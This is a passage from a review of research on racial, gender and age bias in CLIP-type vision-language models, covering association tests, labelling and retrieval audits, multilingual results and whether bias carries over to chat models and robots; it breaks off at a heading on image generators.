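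People also judge strangers' characters from their faces, often wrongly. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) looked for such impressions in 43 CLIP models. The more widely people share an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it. Impressions of traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness or sexuality, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. This may be because these associations are faint in web captions, so a model needs many examples to learn them.

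Wolfe and colleagues also found facial-impression biases in Stable Diffusion image generators. In one of them, XL-Turbo, these biases overlapped with racial biases. As in Girrbach and colleagues' test of Stable Diffusion, the biases could come from the text encoder or the generator's own training images.

### Comparing 131 models

Most of these studies tested only a few models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-type models, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. All the tests measured associations with pleasantness. Some compared pictures with pictures or text with text, and others compared pictures with text. Of the effects, 78.86% went in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people.

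That figure includes eight tests unrelated to social groups, which check whether the models associate flowers with pleasantness more than they do insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. The results of these tests almost always go in the same direction as in people. If they always did, the other 18 tests matched the human direction about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

| More pleasant group, as expected | IAT effect in people | Average effect in the models | Standard deviation in the models |
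|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (over insects) | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments (over weapons) | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European Americans (over African Americans) | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women (over men) | 0.02 to 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young people (over old people) | 1.42 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Ghate and colleagues warn against directly comparing the sizes of human and model effects. Within the models' results, though, the effects for race and age are clearly much weaker and less consistent than those for flowers.

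The researchers then used a regression to find which features of a model predict its effect sizes. The training dataset mattered most. Their baseline was Conceptual 12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose compilers had replaced people's names with "person". Compared with similar models trained on that set, effect sizes were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data, 0.35 higher for those trained on OpenAI's data and 0.61 higher for those trained on DFN, a collection of pairs that a neural network had selected as the most useful. Neither the architecture nor the number of parameters made a significant difference. Al Sahili et al. (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also conclude that bias depends mainly on the source of the training data, and that larger models and datasets are not automatically fairer.

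The result for dataset size is less clear. Effect sizes rose slightly with dataset size (p = 0.037). This would be significant at the common cut-off of 0.05, but Ghate and colleagues used 0.01 and reported no effect. In the facial-impression study, the subtlest biases appeared only with the largest dataset, which is a reason not to rule out an effect.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering training data for model performance, as DFN's filter was designed to do, makes social bias worse. Their regression supports this less firmly than it seems to, because nearly a third of its effect sizes come from tests on flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. If training on a dataset strengthens a model's association between flowers and pleasantness, the model's measured bias rises in this analysis even if its social associations stay the same.

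The same problem affects the paper's finding that bias correlates with better performance on a set of 35 image tasks. The correlations were strong for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82) and for flowers and insects (0.44 to 0.69). For race, one correlation was 0.35, in a test that compared pictures with pictures, but most of the others for race and age were not significant. For gender, the better-performing models associated women less with pleasantness. Performance here means accuracy, and testing whether the association scores predict biased outputs requires separate experiments.

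### Why pictures and text disagree

The direction of a bias can depend on whether a test uses pictures or text. On average, the 131 models placed young people closer to pleasantness in the text-only tests, but old people closer in the picture-only tests. When the tests compared photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average effect for race also reversed, favouring African Americans. This result is awkward because CLIP normally compares photographs with words.

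One reason is that names and faces convey different things. The text tests represent old people partly by old-fashioned names, which are rare on the web, so a model may have learned little about them. A photograph of an old person also shows an expression, clothes and perhaps a setting such as a garden. Another reason is that CLIP's loss contains only cosines between a picture and a caption, so the theory that these cosines follow the associations in the data does not directly cover cosines between two pictures or two pieces of text.

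The choice of examples matters too. Ghate and colleagues took their 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant pictures from a set that people had rated. Nine of the pleasant ones show lakes, so a portrait taken outdoors might well count as more pleasant. Two of the unpleasant ones show Ku Klux Klan rallies, which could make white people score as more unpleasant. Their unpleasant words include "terrorist" and "murderer". Captions probably use both more often for men, and that alone would make women seem more pleasant.

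Ghate and colleagues chose these examples to make the tests more reliable, but this reduced the variance of the effect sizes by only about 5% overall, compared with 34% for text alone. An effect size from a single list of words is therefore weak evidence. A result deserves more trust if it holds when the words change, as the link between Asian faces and foreignness did when Wolfe and Caliskan used "immigrant" instead of "they".

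Pleasantness also captures only part of a stereotype. People can think well of a group and still not want its members as engineers or neighbours. CLIP placed Asian faces closer to both pleasant words and "immigrant", and a test of pleasantness alone would have missed the second association. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, instead tested CLIP's gender associations with occupations and descriptions of character. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled a list of 374 words covering ten types of bias.

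### Faces that differ in one respect

Differences between the photographs can also skew the results, even with a richer set of words. If the women in a test set smile more than the men, a model may place the women closer to "friendly" because of the smiles. FairFace doesn't record expression, lighting or pose, so researchers can't correct for them. The Chicago Face Database keeps all three constant, but its volunteers still differ in many other ways.

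Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, avoided much of this by using computer-made faces. An image generator had produced 100 starting faces and turned each into six versions, a woman and a man for each of three races (Asian, Black and white). The versions kept the same clothing and background and, as far as possible, the same proportions. The generator had then made 29 further variations of each version, changing age, smile, lighting or pose, for a total of 18,000 pictures. Nine people had rated each picture on each attribute to check that the changes worked as intended.

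Hausladen and colleagues took their words from two theories in social psychology, which describe how people judge others by qualities such as warmth, competence and political outlook. They scored each face by its cosine similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person", minus its similarity to "a photo of a person". They subtracted the second similarity because the neutral phrase was already closer to some groups than to others. It was closest to Asian women and furthest from Black men, which doesn't fit well with the idea that CLIP treats a person as white by default.

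Changing only a face's race, gender or age affected its scores, so differences in lighting or expression cannot explain all the bias that earlier studies found. But age affected the scores less than smiling did, and about as much as lighting did. Swapping one starting face for another within the same group had the largest effect.

Lighting and pose are less of a problem for association tests than facial expression is. A change in lighting or pose tended to raise or lower the scores for positive and negative words together, so a test that subtracts one from the other would cancel much of the effect. A smile moved the scores in opposite directions, so subtraction would add the two shifts together. Expression is therefore the most important influence to control, and the studies that used neutral faces from the Chicago database are more reliable in this respect than those that used FairFace.

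Black women stood out most. When they frowned, they had the lowest scores of the six groups on seven of the eight measures, including some negative ones. When they smiled most broadly, they had the highest competence score, though that score also fell more steeply with age than any other group's. An audit that compared only the average scores of Black and white women could miss these patterns, because a group that scores lowest when frowning and highest when smiling may have an unremarkable average.

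These age patterns did not appear when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 53,000 real photographs from FairFace and a similar set. They think that uncontrolled differences between the photographs hid the patterns. The image generator may instead have created the patterns, for example by changing hair or make-up along with race, which the raters weren't asked about. The researchers found small differences in brightness between the groups, which they left for later work. They also compared the computer-made faces with the real photographs on six standard measures of bias and got similar results. This suggests that the averages are reliable, but it doesn't show whether the age patterns are real, because only the computer-made faces contain them.

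The experiment used a single version of CLIP, and it varied age only in faces with the same expression, lighting and pose. Nobody yet knows whether newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 treat Black women's faces the same way. Testing real photographs of the same people frowning and smiling under the same light would show whether the pattern exists outside the generated faces.

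## Tests of how CLIP labels and retrieves photographs of people

Association tests measure distances between embeddings, but people who use CLIP see only a label on a photograph or a page of search results. Both depend on which label or image ranks first. In 2021, OpenAI tested how its own model labels photographs of people, and several later audits reused its list of labels.

### OpenAI's test on FairFace

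In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested whether one of the larger CLIP models would assign insulting labels to some groups more often than others. They gave the model 10,000 FairFace photographs and 21 labels. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender, one for each combination in FairFace. The other seven were four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). The last column of the table is the sum of the other two.

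| Perceived race | Non-human label | Crime label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as Indian faces, the group with the next-highest rate. It gave men a crime label 16.5% of the time and women 9.8%. It also distinguished men from women with over 95% accuracy in every racial group, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

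CLIP gave insulting labels to about the same share of Black, white and Indian faces, but the kind of insult differed. Nearly half of the insulting labels on Black faces described the person as an animal, a far larger share than for any other group, including white faces (18%) and Indian faces (24%).

### Why white faces got the most crime labels

The crime column is harder to explain because it contradicts both the usual stereotype and the pattern in LAION-400M, where white people are underrepresented beside crime words. The most likely explanation is that the other fourteen labels fit white faces poorly. CLIP assigns whichever label scores highest, so "criminal" can win even if it fits poorly too. Hamidieh and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP links the label "white" with white faces more weakly than it links other racial labels with their groups. Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that "a photo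 of a person" often scores higher than every racial label for white faces also suggests this weaker link.

Suppose a photograph of a white man has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the label for white men and 0.23 with "criminal", while a photograph of a Black man has 0.26 with the label for Black men and 0.24 with "criminal". CLIP picks the label with the higher similarity, so it labels only the white man a criminal, even though the Black man's photograph is closer to "criminal". A strong racial label could also explain the low figure for East Asian faces. For Indian faces, the explanation needs an extra assumption, perhaps that the label is weak because "Indian" can also mean Native American. These explanations remain hypotheses because Agarwal and colleagues published only the final labels, not the cosines.

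The researchers tested how a missing label affected the results by age. With the original list, CLIP gave a crime or non-human label to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9. The harmless labels described men and women, so none suited a child. When the researchers added "child" to the list, the figure fell to 4.3%. It halved for people aged 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, and changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any older group.

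Both runs used the same model and embeddings. A developer who left out the label "child" would have built a system that gave insulting labels to a third of children, and adding it would have prevented most of these errors. The researchers reported this result by age and not by race, so it is unclear whether adding "child" also narrowed the gap between Black faces and others.

The list of descriptions CLIP chooses from also affects how it labels pictures of things other than people. When OpenAI's researchers asked CLIP to choose a description for pictures from surveillance cameras, it was right 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when they added a nearly correct description to each list, such as "parking lot with red car" for a picture with a white car.

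### Members of Congress and the choice of cut-off

A photo tagger can attach every label whose probability exceeds some cut-off, rather than only the most probable label. The tags then depend on the cut-off as well as the list of labels. Agarwal and colleagues studied this with pictures of members of the US Congress. The members all have the same job, so a difference between the occupations that CLIP assigns to men and to women can't reflect a real difference in their work.

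The first list contained 300 occupations. With a cut-off of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". With a cut-off of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

If CLIP spread its probability evenly over 300 labels, each would get 0.33%, so the lower cut-off includes labels that score barely above an even share. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, a label with 4% and one with 0.5% differ by only about 0.02 in cosine similarity. An app that displays only the best label would never show the weaker ones, but a search tool might, because a search of a portrait collection for "housekeeper" returns the closest matches, however poor they are.

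The researchers made a second list by combining the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image services had returned for the same pictures. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "blonde", more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". With the lower cut-off, it also attached words about appearance to men, such as "suit" and "tie".

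A label can be correct and still reflect a stereotype, but some of this pattern may have come from the list of labels that CLIP had to choose from. The list included labels from Google's service, which earlier researchers had found described women by their appearance in the same way.

Choosing between two labels also involves an implicit cut-off, because CLIP picks "man" whenever that label's cosine similarity to the image is even slightly higher than that of "woman". *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) shows how this can skew results when a picture offers few clues. On smartphone photographs of whole faces, an OpenAI CLIP model labelled 97.6% of men and 93.7% of women correctly. On crops of the area around the eyes, it labelled 98.8% of men correctly but only 54.9% of women, mistaking nearly half the women for men.

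Shifting the cut-off removed much of this bias. Training a classifier on the embeddings brought only modest further gains, and the best accuracy on the eye crops was 86%. The embeddings evidently held much information about gender that the ordinary zero-shot rule did not use, because "man" consistently scored too high.

### More training data, and a list of insults

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated OpenAI's test to find out how a larger training dataset changes the labels a model assigns. They kept the seven insulting labels but replaced the fourteen race and gender labels with one, "human being". They used the neutral portraits of volunteers from the Chicago Face Database.

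The researchers tested 14 publicly available models, but only three designs had one version trained on LAION-400M and another on LAION-2B. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have about 150 million parameters, and ViT-L/14 has 428 million. The table gives the share of men each design labelled "criminal", first for the version trained on the smaller dataset and then for the version trained on the larger.

| Men | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
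|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

The paper reports that the larger dataset raised the rate of "criminal" predictions in ViT-L/14 by 65 percentage points for Black men (a more than sixfold rise), 69 points for Latino men and 53 points for White men. In the smaller ViT-B/32, it lowered the rate by 20 points for Black men and 47 points for Latino men. The paper's summary gives the figures for Black and Latino men as percentages and attributes them to larger and smaller models in general, but each pair comes from a single design.

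The list of labels explains why the numbers are so extreme. Seven of the eight labels are insulting, so a model choosing at random would give 88% of the volunteers an insulting label. With OpenAI's list, it would have given one to a third of them. The only harmless option is "human being", which people presumably rarely write under a photograph. The portraits may also have made insulting labels more likely, since they look rather like police mugshots.

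A rise in "criminal" doesn't necessarily mean a rise in insults overall. In the researchers' breakdown by label, which averages the models slightly differently, "criminal" rose by 63 points for Black men in ViT-L/14 with the larger dataset, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1, so one insult had mostly replaced another. In the same model, "human being" fell most for white women, by 56 points. In both smaller designs, "human being" became more common for every group.

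The gap between groups can also grow while the rates fall. ViT-B/32's rate of labeling Black men as criminals fell by 20 points, but its rate for white men fell by 56, so the gap grew from 10 points to 46. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the version trained on LAION-400M labeled almost every man a criminal, which left little room for a difference.

The ranking of the groups is more consistent than the effect of the data. In all six columns of results, Black men were labeled "criminal" more often than other men, Asian men least often, and Black women more often than other women. In OpenAI's test, white faces had received more crime labels than Black faces. If that was because the "white" labels competed weakly, removing the racial labels should reverse the order, and the order did reverse here. But the models and photographs also changed, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Running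 both lists of labels on the same model and photographs would show whether the labels caused the reversal.

Non-human labels almost disappeared in this test. The change could be due to the new label, the new models or the use of clean studio portraits instead of ordinary Flickr pictures like those in FairFace.

Birhane and colleagues caution that the models' brittleness "allows for trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative", for example by replacing "human being" with a synonym. They add that differences in batch size and length of training probably influenced the outcome. The test compared only three designs, so it can't establish a general rule about dataset size, but it does show that more data brought no reliable improvement.

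### From labels to search results

Search avoids the forced choice between labels. The user types one phrase, and the photographs compete with each other for a place near the top. Researchers often summarise the outcome with a measure called skew, which compares a group's share of the top results with the share one would expect:

skew(group) = ln(actual share of the top results / expected share)

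If half the photographs in a collection show men, but 80 of the first 100 results do, the skew for men is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. For women it is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A skew of zero means that a group's share of the results matches its share of the collection. Studies tend to report the largest skew for any group. With two groups of equal size, this cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. With fourteen, it can reach ln 14, or 2.64, so skews for gender and for race are not directly comparable.

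Ranking exaggerates differences between groups most at the top. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of photographs of men and women, and each group's scores for some phrase follow a bell curve with the same spread, but men's average is half a standard deviation higher, a medium effect. Men would make up about 60% of the top-scoring half of the photographs and about 85% of the top 0.1%. If the collection is large, the first page of search results shows only photographs from the extreme top of the ranking.

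Hamidieh and colleagues ran such searches with the 374 words in their So-B-IT list. For each word they retrieved the 100 closest pictures from FairFace, roughly the top 0.1%. Instead of skew they used normalised entropy, which is 1 when every group appears equally often and 0 when only one group appears. The search with 80 men and 20 women would score 0.72. Entropy measures how evenly the groups appear but not which group appears most, so the researchers also looked at who was in the pictures.

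In tests of four CLIP-type models, gender bias was by far the strongest for occupations, while racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. A model trained on LAION-2B had the least racial bias of the four and the most gender bias. The least gender bias and the most racial bias were in a model whose developers had tried to remove its gender bias.

Some results showed bias against a combination of race and gender. More than half of the pictures that the LAION-2B model retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women. If FairFace's fourteen combinations of race and gender were equally common, Indian women would make up about 7% of the results, so their skew is at least ln(0.50/0.071), or 1.95. A test of gender alone would have shown that women were overrepresented, but not that most of the women were Indian.

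Such results may not come only from the model's own bias, because FairFace pictures often include some clothing or background, which might suggest a home or a farm. The researchers go too far when they rule out other explanations on the grounds that the pictures show only faces.

Hamidieh and colleagues also list the word in each category most closely associated with each group, along with an effect size. Girrbach and colleagues note that the effect size is the same measure as in Wolfe and colleagues' association tests, except that it compares one group with everybody else. Among the crime words, the LAION-2B model most closely associated white people with "psychopath" (0.32), Black people with "felon" (0.37), Latino people with "gang-related" (0.20) and Middle Eastern people with "terrorist" (1.05).

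Every group must have some top word, so only the effect sizes are informative. The first three effects are fairly small, and the fourth is very large. The fourth is good evidence that the link between Middle Eastern people and crime in LAION's captions did carry over into CLIP, at least for "terrorist", although Girrbach and colleagues could not trace it there.

The results for gender also need to be read carefully. "Ambitious" was the behaviour word closest to men (0.53) and "bossy" the one closest to women (0.60), a familiar stereotype. But the top occupations, "delivery man" and "princess", already specify a gender, and the top crime word for women, "abnormal", had an effect of only 0.02.

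### Model size against training data

Al Sahili et al., in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effects of model size, data quantity and data source. They compared a smaller and a larger encoder, each in three versions: OpenAI's own, one trained on LAION-400M and one trained on LAION-2B. The test pictures came from FairFace and from PATA, which contains 4,934 pictures of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

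Their measure, also named "Max Skew", is the difference between two groups' rates divided by the smaller rate, not the logarithm above. If a model labels 12% of one group "criminal" and 8% of another, the measure is 0.5. For race, they averaged it over all pairs of groups, so a group with a very low rate can dominate the result. In OpenAI's 2021 results, for example, the measure would be about 18 for crime labels on white faces (24.9%) and East Asian faces (1.3%).

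| Gap in crime labels | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI data, smaller encoder | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| OpenAI data, larger encoder | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| LAION-400M, smaller encoder | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| LAION-400M, larger encoder | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| LAION-2B, smaller encoder | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
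| LAION-2B, larger encoder | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

With LAION data, the larger encoder had a wider racial gap than the smaller one in all four comparisons. With OpenAI's data, the larger encoder had a much narrower gender gap on both sets of pictures. Its racial gap was nearly three times as large as the smaller encoder's on FairFace but less than half as large on PATA, so Al Sahili et al.'s description of its racial bias as flat is true only on average.

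Their claim that more data worsened every measure of bias doesn't match their table. Besides crime, they tested words for warmth and for power or status, giving 24 comparisons between LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The gap was wider with the larger dataset in 14 of these and narrower in 10. There is better evidence that the data's source affects bias, though the paper's abstract reverses the direction of the effect. The models trained on LAION-400M had a wider gender gap in crime labels than OpenAI's models in three of four comparisons, and a narrower racial gap in three of four.

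So it is hard to say that any one factor matters most. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on bias in the embeddings of 131 models, and six models are too few to overturn that finding. But the results from the six suggest that the effect of size on labels may depend on the data, which an average over many models could hide.

Birhane and colleagues also audited the larger LAION models, and their results were very different from those of Al Sahili et al. Al Sahili et al. found that models trained on either dataset gave crime labels to 3% of FairFace pictures. Birhane and colleagues used the Chicago portraits and included only one harmless label. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12% with one training dataset to 77% with the other.

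In OpenAI's smaller model, 62% of FairFace portraits were closest to a negative word about warmth, such as "unfriendly". Al Sahili et al. treat this as the most widespread harm they found, but the rate may be not far above chance. If half the available words were negative, as in the same team's later study, a model choosing at random would pick a negative word 50% of the time.

### Other languages and newer encoders

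In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver extended their tests beyond English. They used three CLIP-type models adapted to many languages and translated the labels into nine languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Finnish and Xhosa. They report that every model had a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart, and that bias was worse in languages with grammatical gender.

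The effect of grammar could have causes other than stereotypes. The Spanish word *ladrón* (thief) is masculine, so a model that places it closer to men may partly have learned Spanish correctly. The researchers also found that a model with one text encoder shared by all its languages carried English gender stereotypes into languages such as Turkish and Finnish. This is stronger evidence of stereotyping, because those languages have no grammatical gender that could explain the result.

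The numbers are unreliable. The first version of the paper lists a gap of 2.58 for one model in English as its gender gap on crime in the text, its gender gap on power and status in one table, and its racial gap on crime in another. If the last of these is right, the model's gender gap on crime was only 0.07, well below that of the English-only models, which would contradict the claim about every model.

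Xhosa, a South African language with few captioned pictures on the web, stands out most. Al Sahili and colleagues report the share of pictures that received a crime label, although their appendix defines this figure inconsistently. Taken at face value, the share was higher in Xhosa than in English for all three models on both sets of pictures, and in one case it rose from 4% to 60%. A model that has barely learned Xhosa may match its phrases to pictures almost arbitrarily, so the increase could reflect poor comprehension rather than prejudice. Mistranslation is another possible cause, because the researchers translated the labels with a language model and checked only a few of the translations. Whatever the cause, a person tagged as a thief would be equally insulted.

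The final version of the study adds SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 encoder. Al Sahili and colleagues found that it had smaller gaps for warmth and for power and status, but the associations with crime persisted and were stronger in Xhosa than in English. SigLIP 2 also carried English gender stereotypes into gender-neutral languages. These results are more relevant to current products than results from the 2021 model, and they suggest that newer training has weakened some stereotypes without removing the ones about crime.

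The original tests didn't cover newer encoders that let a user direct the model to part of a picture by typing a phrase. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examines these encoders. If a user typed "suspicious person" for a picture of a crowd, the model would compare how well each person matched the phrase, much as a search does with photographs.

The audit uses mosaics of photographs and 4,317 real pictures containing 15,161 people, with prompts about crime, jobs, wealth, character and animals. It includes 14 prompts about crime, and its uncertainty estimates account for the choice of both prompts and pictures. OpenAI's test and Birhane and colleagues' audit each relied on three crime words in a single list, so neither could separate a model's bias from the effects of the particular words chosen.

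## Experiments on whether the bias carries over to systems built on CLIP

A search tool that ranks photographs by cosine similarity uses CLIP's embeddings directly. A robot, an image generator or a chat model passes them through further networks, which have learned from other data and may weaken, strengthen or replace the associations in the embeddings. Researchers use the term "bias transfer" when a system inherits bias from the pretrained model it is built on. Some test for it by checking whether systems built on more biased embeddings tend to be more biased. Others change one part of a system and observe the effect on the output.

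### Retrieval

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied the simplest case, in which nothing comes between the embedding and the result. They tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2 on six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. A typical experiment used 1,000 faces per group, drawn from Chicago Face Database portraits and blends of them, and about 20,000 English words that people had rated for pleasantness. It had three steps:

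1. For each face, they took the average cosine with the 25 most pleasant words, subtracted the average with the 25 least pleasant, and divided by the spread of all 50 cosines. This is the intrinsic bias.
2. They retrieved the 500 words closest to the face and averaged their pleasantness ratings. This is the extrinsic bias.
3. They ranked the 1,000 faces of a group by each measure and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

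Other experiments used text to search for pictures, or measured how strongly pleasant and unpleasant items retrieved each group. The correlation averaged 0.83 across 114 analyses. Of these, 42 were baselines, which test, for instance, whether a pleasant landscape retrieves pleasant words. The other 72, which concern bias, averaged about 0.82, so the baselines barely raised the overall average.

Both measures use the same cosine similarities between faces and words. The first is high when a face is closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and the second is high when the words closest to the face are pleasant. The first measure's 50 words are also among the 20,000 that the second searches. Some of the agreement between the measures therefore comes from how they are constructed, but it is not known how much.

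Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship is not trivial, because its strength varies between groups. When they used the names of groups to search a set of rated pictures, BLIP-2 gave a correlation of 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. They suspect that the models have learned too little about Asian and Black men. The variation shows that the agreement can fail, but it answers only part of the objection, because a shared calculation can produce a correlation without fixing its size. A firmer test would use one set of words to measure the embeddings and another for the search, or reduce the bias in the embeddings and see whether the results change.

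Another limitation is that each correlation compares faces within one group, so it could be 0.83 for every group even if the model treated all six the same on average. Ghate and colleagues report separate scores for the differences between groups. Black women were closest to unpleasantness (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31), and Asian women were closest to pleasantness (1.21). They standardised these scores, so the scores show the order of the groups but not how far apart they were.

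The same caution applies to their finding that larger models pass on more bias. For white women's faces, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. The two measures agree more closely in the larger model, but this could happen without any increase in bias. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

Developers often use CLIP's embeddings directly to score how well a generator's pictures follow its prompts, and bias in these scores can also affect which systems they choose to build. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) tested this scoring on pictures of medical staff. For the prompt "doctor", pictures of men scored 0.02 higher on average than pictures of women, and for "nurse" they scored 0.061 lower. A generator that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score more than 5% higher than a balanced one. A developer who picked the generator with the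 best score would favor the stereotype, much as a CLIP filter may when it selects training data.

### Ten CLIP models in ten chat models

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for the same link in systems with more parts but did not find it. From 29 open CLIP models, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small network called a connector, which turns image embeddings into a form the language model can use. They trained only the connector, using the same data and settings for all ten chat models, so only the CLIP model differed at the start.

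The study measured CLIP's bias by how unevenly it found the right captions for pictures of different groups and by how skewed its search results were. For the chat models, it compared the accuracy of answers and the quality of captions across groups, and measured how much answers and captions exaggerated links between a group and other content. Combining these measures for gender, skin tone and other attributes gave 28 correlations, none of them statistically significant. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the chat models, which are not quite the same thing.

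With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual level, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate link. But most of the 28 correlations were weak, which makes a strong and general link unlikely.

Part of the reason may be that a single bias score describes a CLIP model poorly. Ramos and colleagues sorted 4,614 pictures of people into clusters such as sports, music and watermarked photographs, and measured bias in each. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. The ranking of the models resembled the overall ranking only on the watermarked pictures (correlations of 0.59 for gender and 0.56 for skin tone). Some clusters were small, so chance must account for part of this variation. But if a CLIP model's score depends so much on the test pictures, it is unlikely to predict a chat model's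 bias on different ones.

Ramos and colleagues favour another explanation, that training the connector makes the models alike. For each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of pictures, then compared these similarities across models. The average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. They take this as proof that any CLIP model converges on whatever the language model requires, which would make its original bias largely irrelevant.

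That is plausible, but the measure can't prove it, because it can show high agreement even when two models disagree. Suppose one model gives two pairs of pictures similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The models rank the pairs in opposite order, yet the cosine between the two lists is 0.993. Agreement would also rise if the connector merely pushed all pictures closer together, whatever happened to the associations.

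### When to expect transfer

Studies of language models had already found similar results. In 2022, Steed and colleagues found that reducing a language model's bias before fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested this again on tasks including predicting occupations from online biographies, and found that bias in the fine-tuning data accounted for most of the variation in the final bias.

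Pretraining still has some influence. In the same experiments, changing the associations in the fine-tuning data sometimes changed the model's behaviour, but only in models without any pretraining, so pretraining evidently made the models harder to change. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases from pretraining tend to survive fine-tuning even when the new data do not contain them. Ramos and colleagues cite research on vision models that may reconcile these findings. In that research, the original bias mattered only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased.

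A little algebra shows why these cases differ. Suppose a system scores each picture by multiplying its embedding by a list of weights w and adding up the results. If m₁ and m₂ are the average embeddings of two groups, the gap between their average scores is

gap = w · (m₁ − m₂)

In zero-shot retrieval, w is CLIP's embedding of the search phrase, and the gap is the difference between groups in their images' average cosine similarity to that phrase. The bias carries over in full because retrieval uses CLIP's text and image embeddings unchanged.

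A developer who trains a classifier on frozen embeddings replaces w. If gender does not help to predict the right answer in the new data, training tends to give it little weight, and the gap can shrink even though m₁ and m₂ do not change. This may be why the classifier that Maity and colleagues trained on balanced biographies did not confuse female attorneys with paralegals. If the new data contain the stereotype, the classifier will probably learn to use it. Fine-tuning the encoder as well changes m₁ and m₂, though a short run on few examples may barely change them.

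So freezing CLIP does not guarantee that its bias carries over. The CLIP models in the experiment by Ramos and colleagues were also frozen, but a trained connector and a language model processed their output. CLIP's bias is likely to appear in a system's output when the system uses the embeddings directly. Other systems should be tested in their finished form.

### Robots

In an early test of a finished system, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) audited one of several methods that used CLIP to let people command a robot arm in ordinary words. They gave the robot blocks with portraits on them and instructions such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". In the trial they illustrate, the robot first put a block showing a Black man's face into the box. Nothing in the portraits shows whether anyone is a criminal, so the robot should have left the blocks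 alone. Over many trials, its choices differed by race and gender.

The study also looked at how well the robot handled the blocks. A poster by Hundt reports a gap of 7.1% and lists the four largest differences, all between Black women and a group of men. As an example of how a difference in recognition could cause economic loss, the poster describes a warehouse where robots fail more often on packages that show certain faces. Workers would have to handle those packages by hand, which would make the products more expensive. Nobody has reported such a case.

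Hundt and colleagues audited a single system, so their results can't separate CLIP's contribution from that of the robot's own training. The experiment is also now mainly of historical interest, since researchers had turned to robots directed by language models by the time of *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). But a robot can make the same basic mistake with either type of model, by acting on a description that nothing visible could support.

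### Image generators

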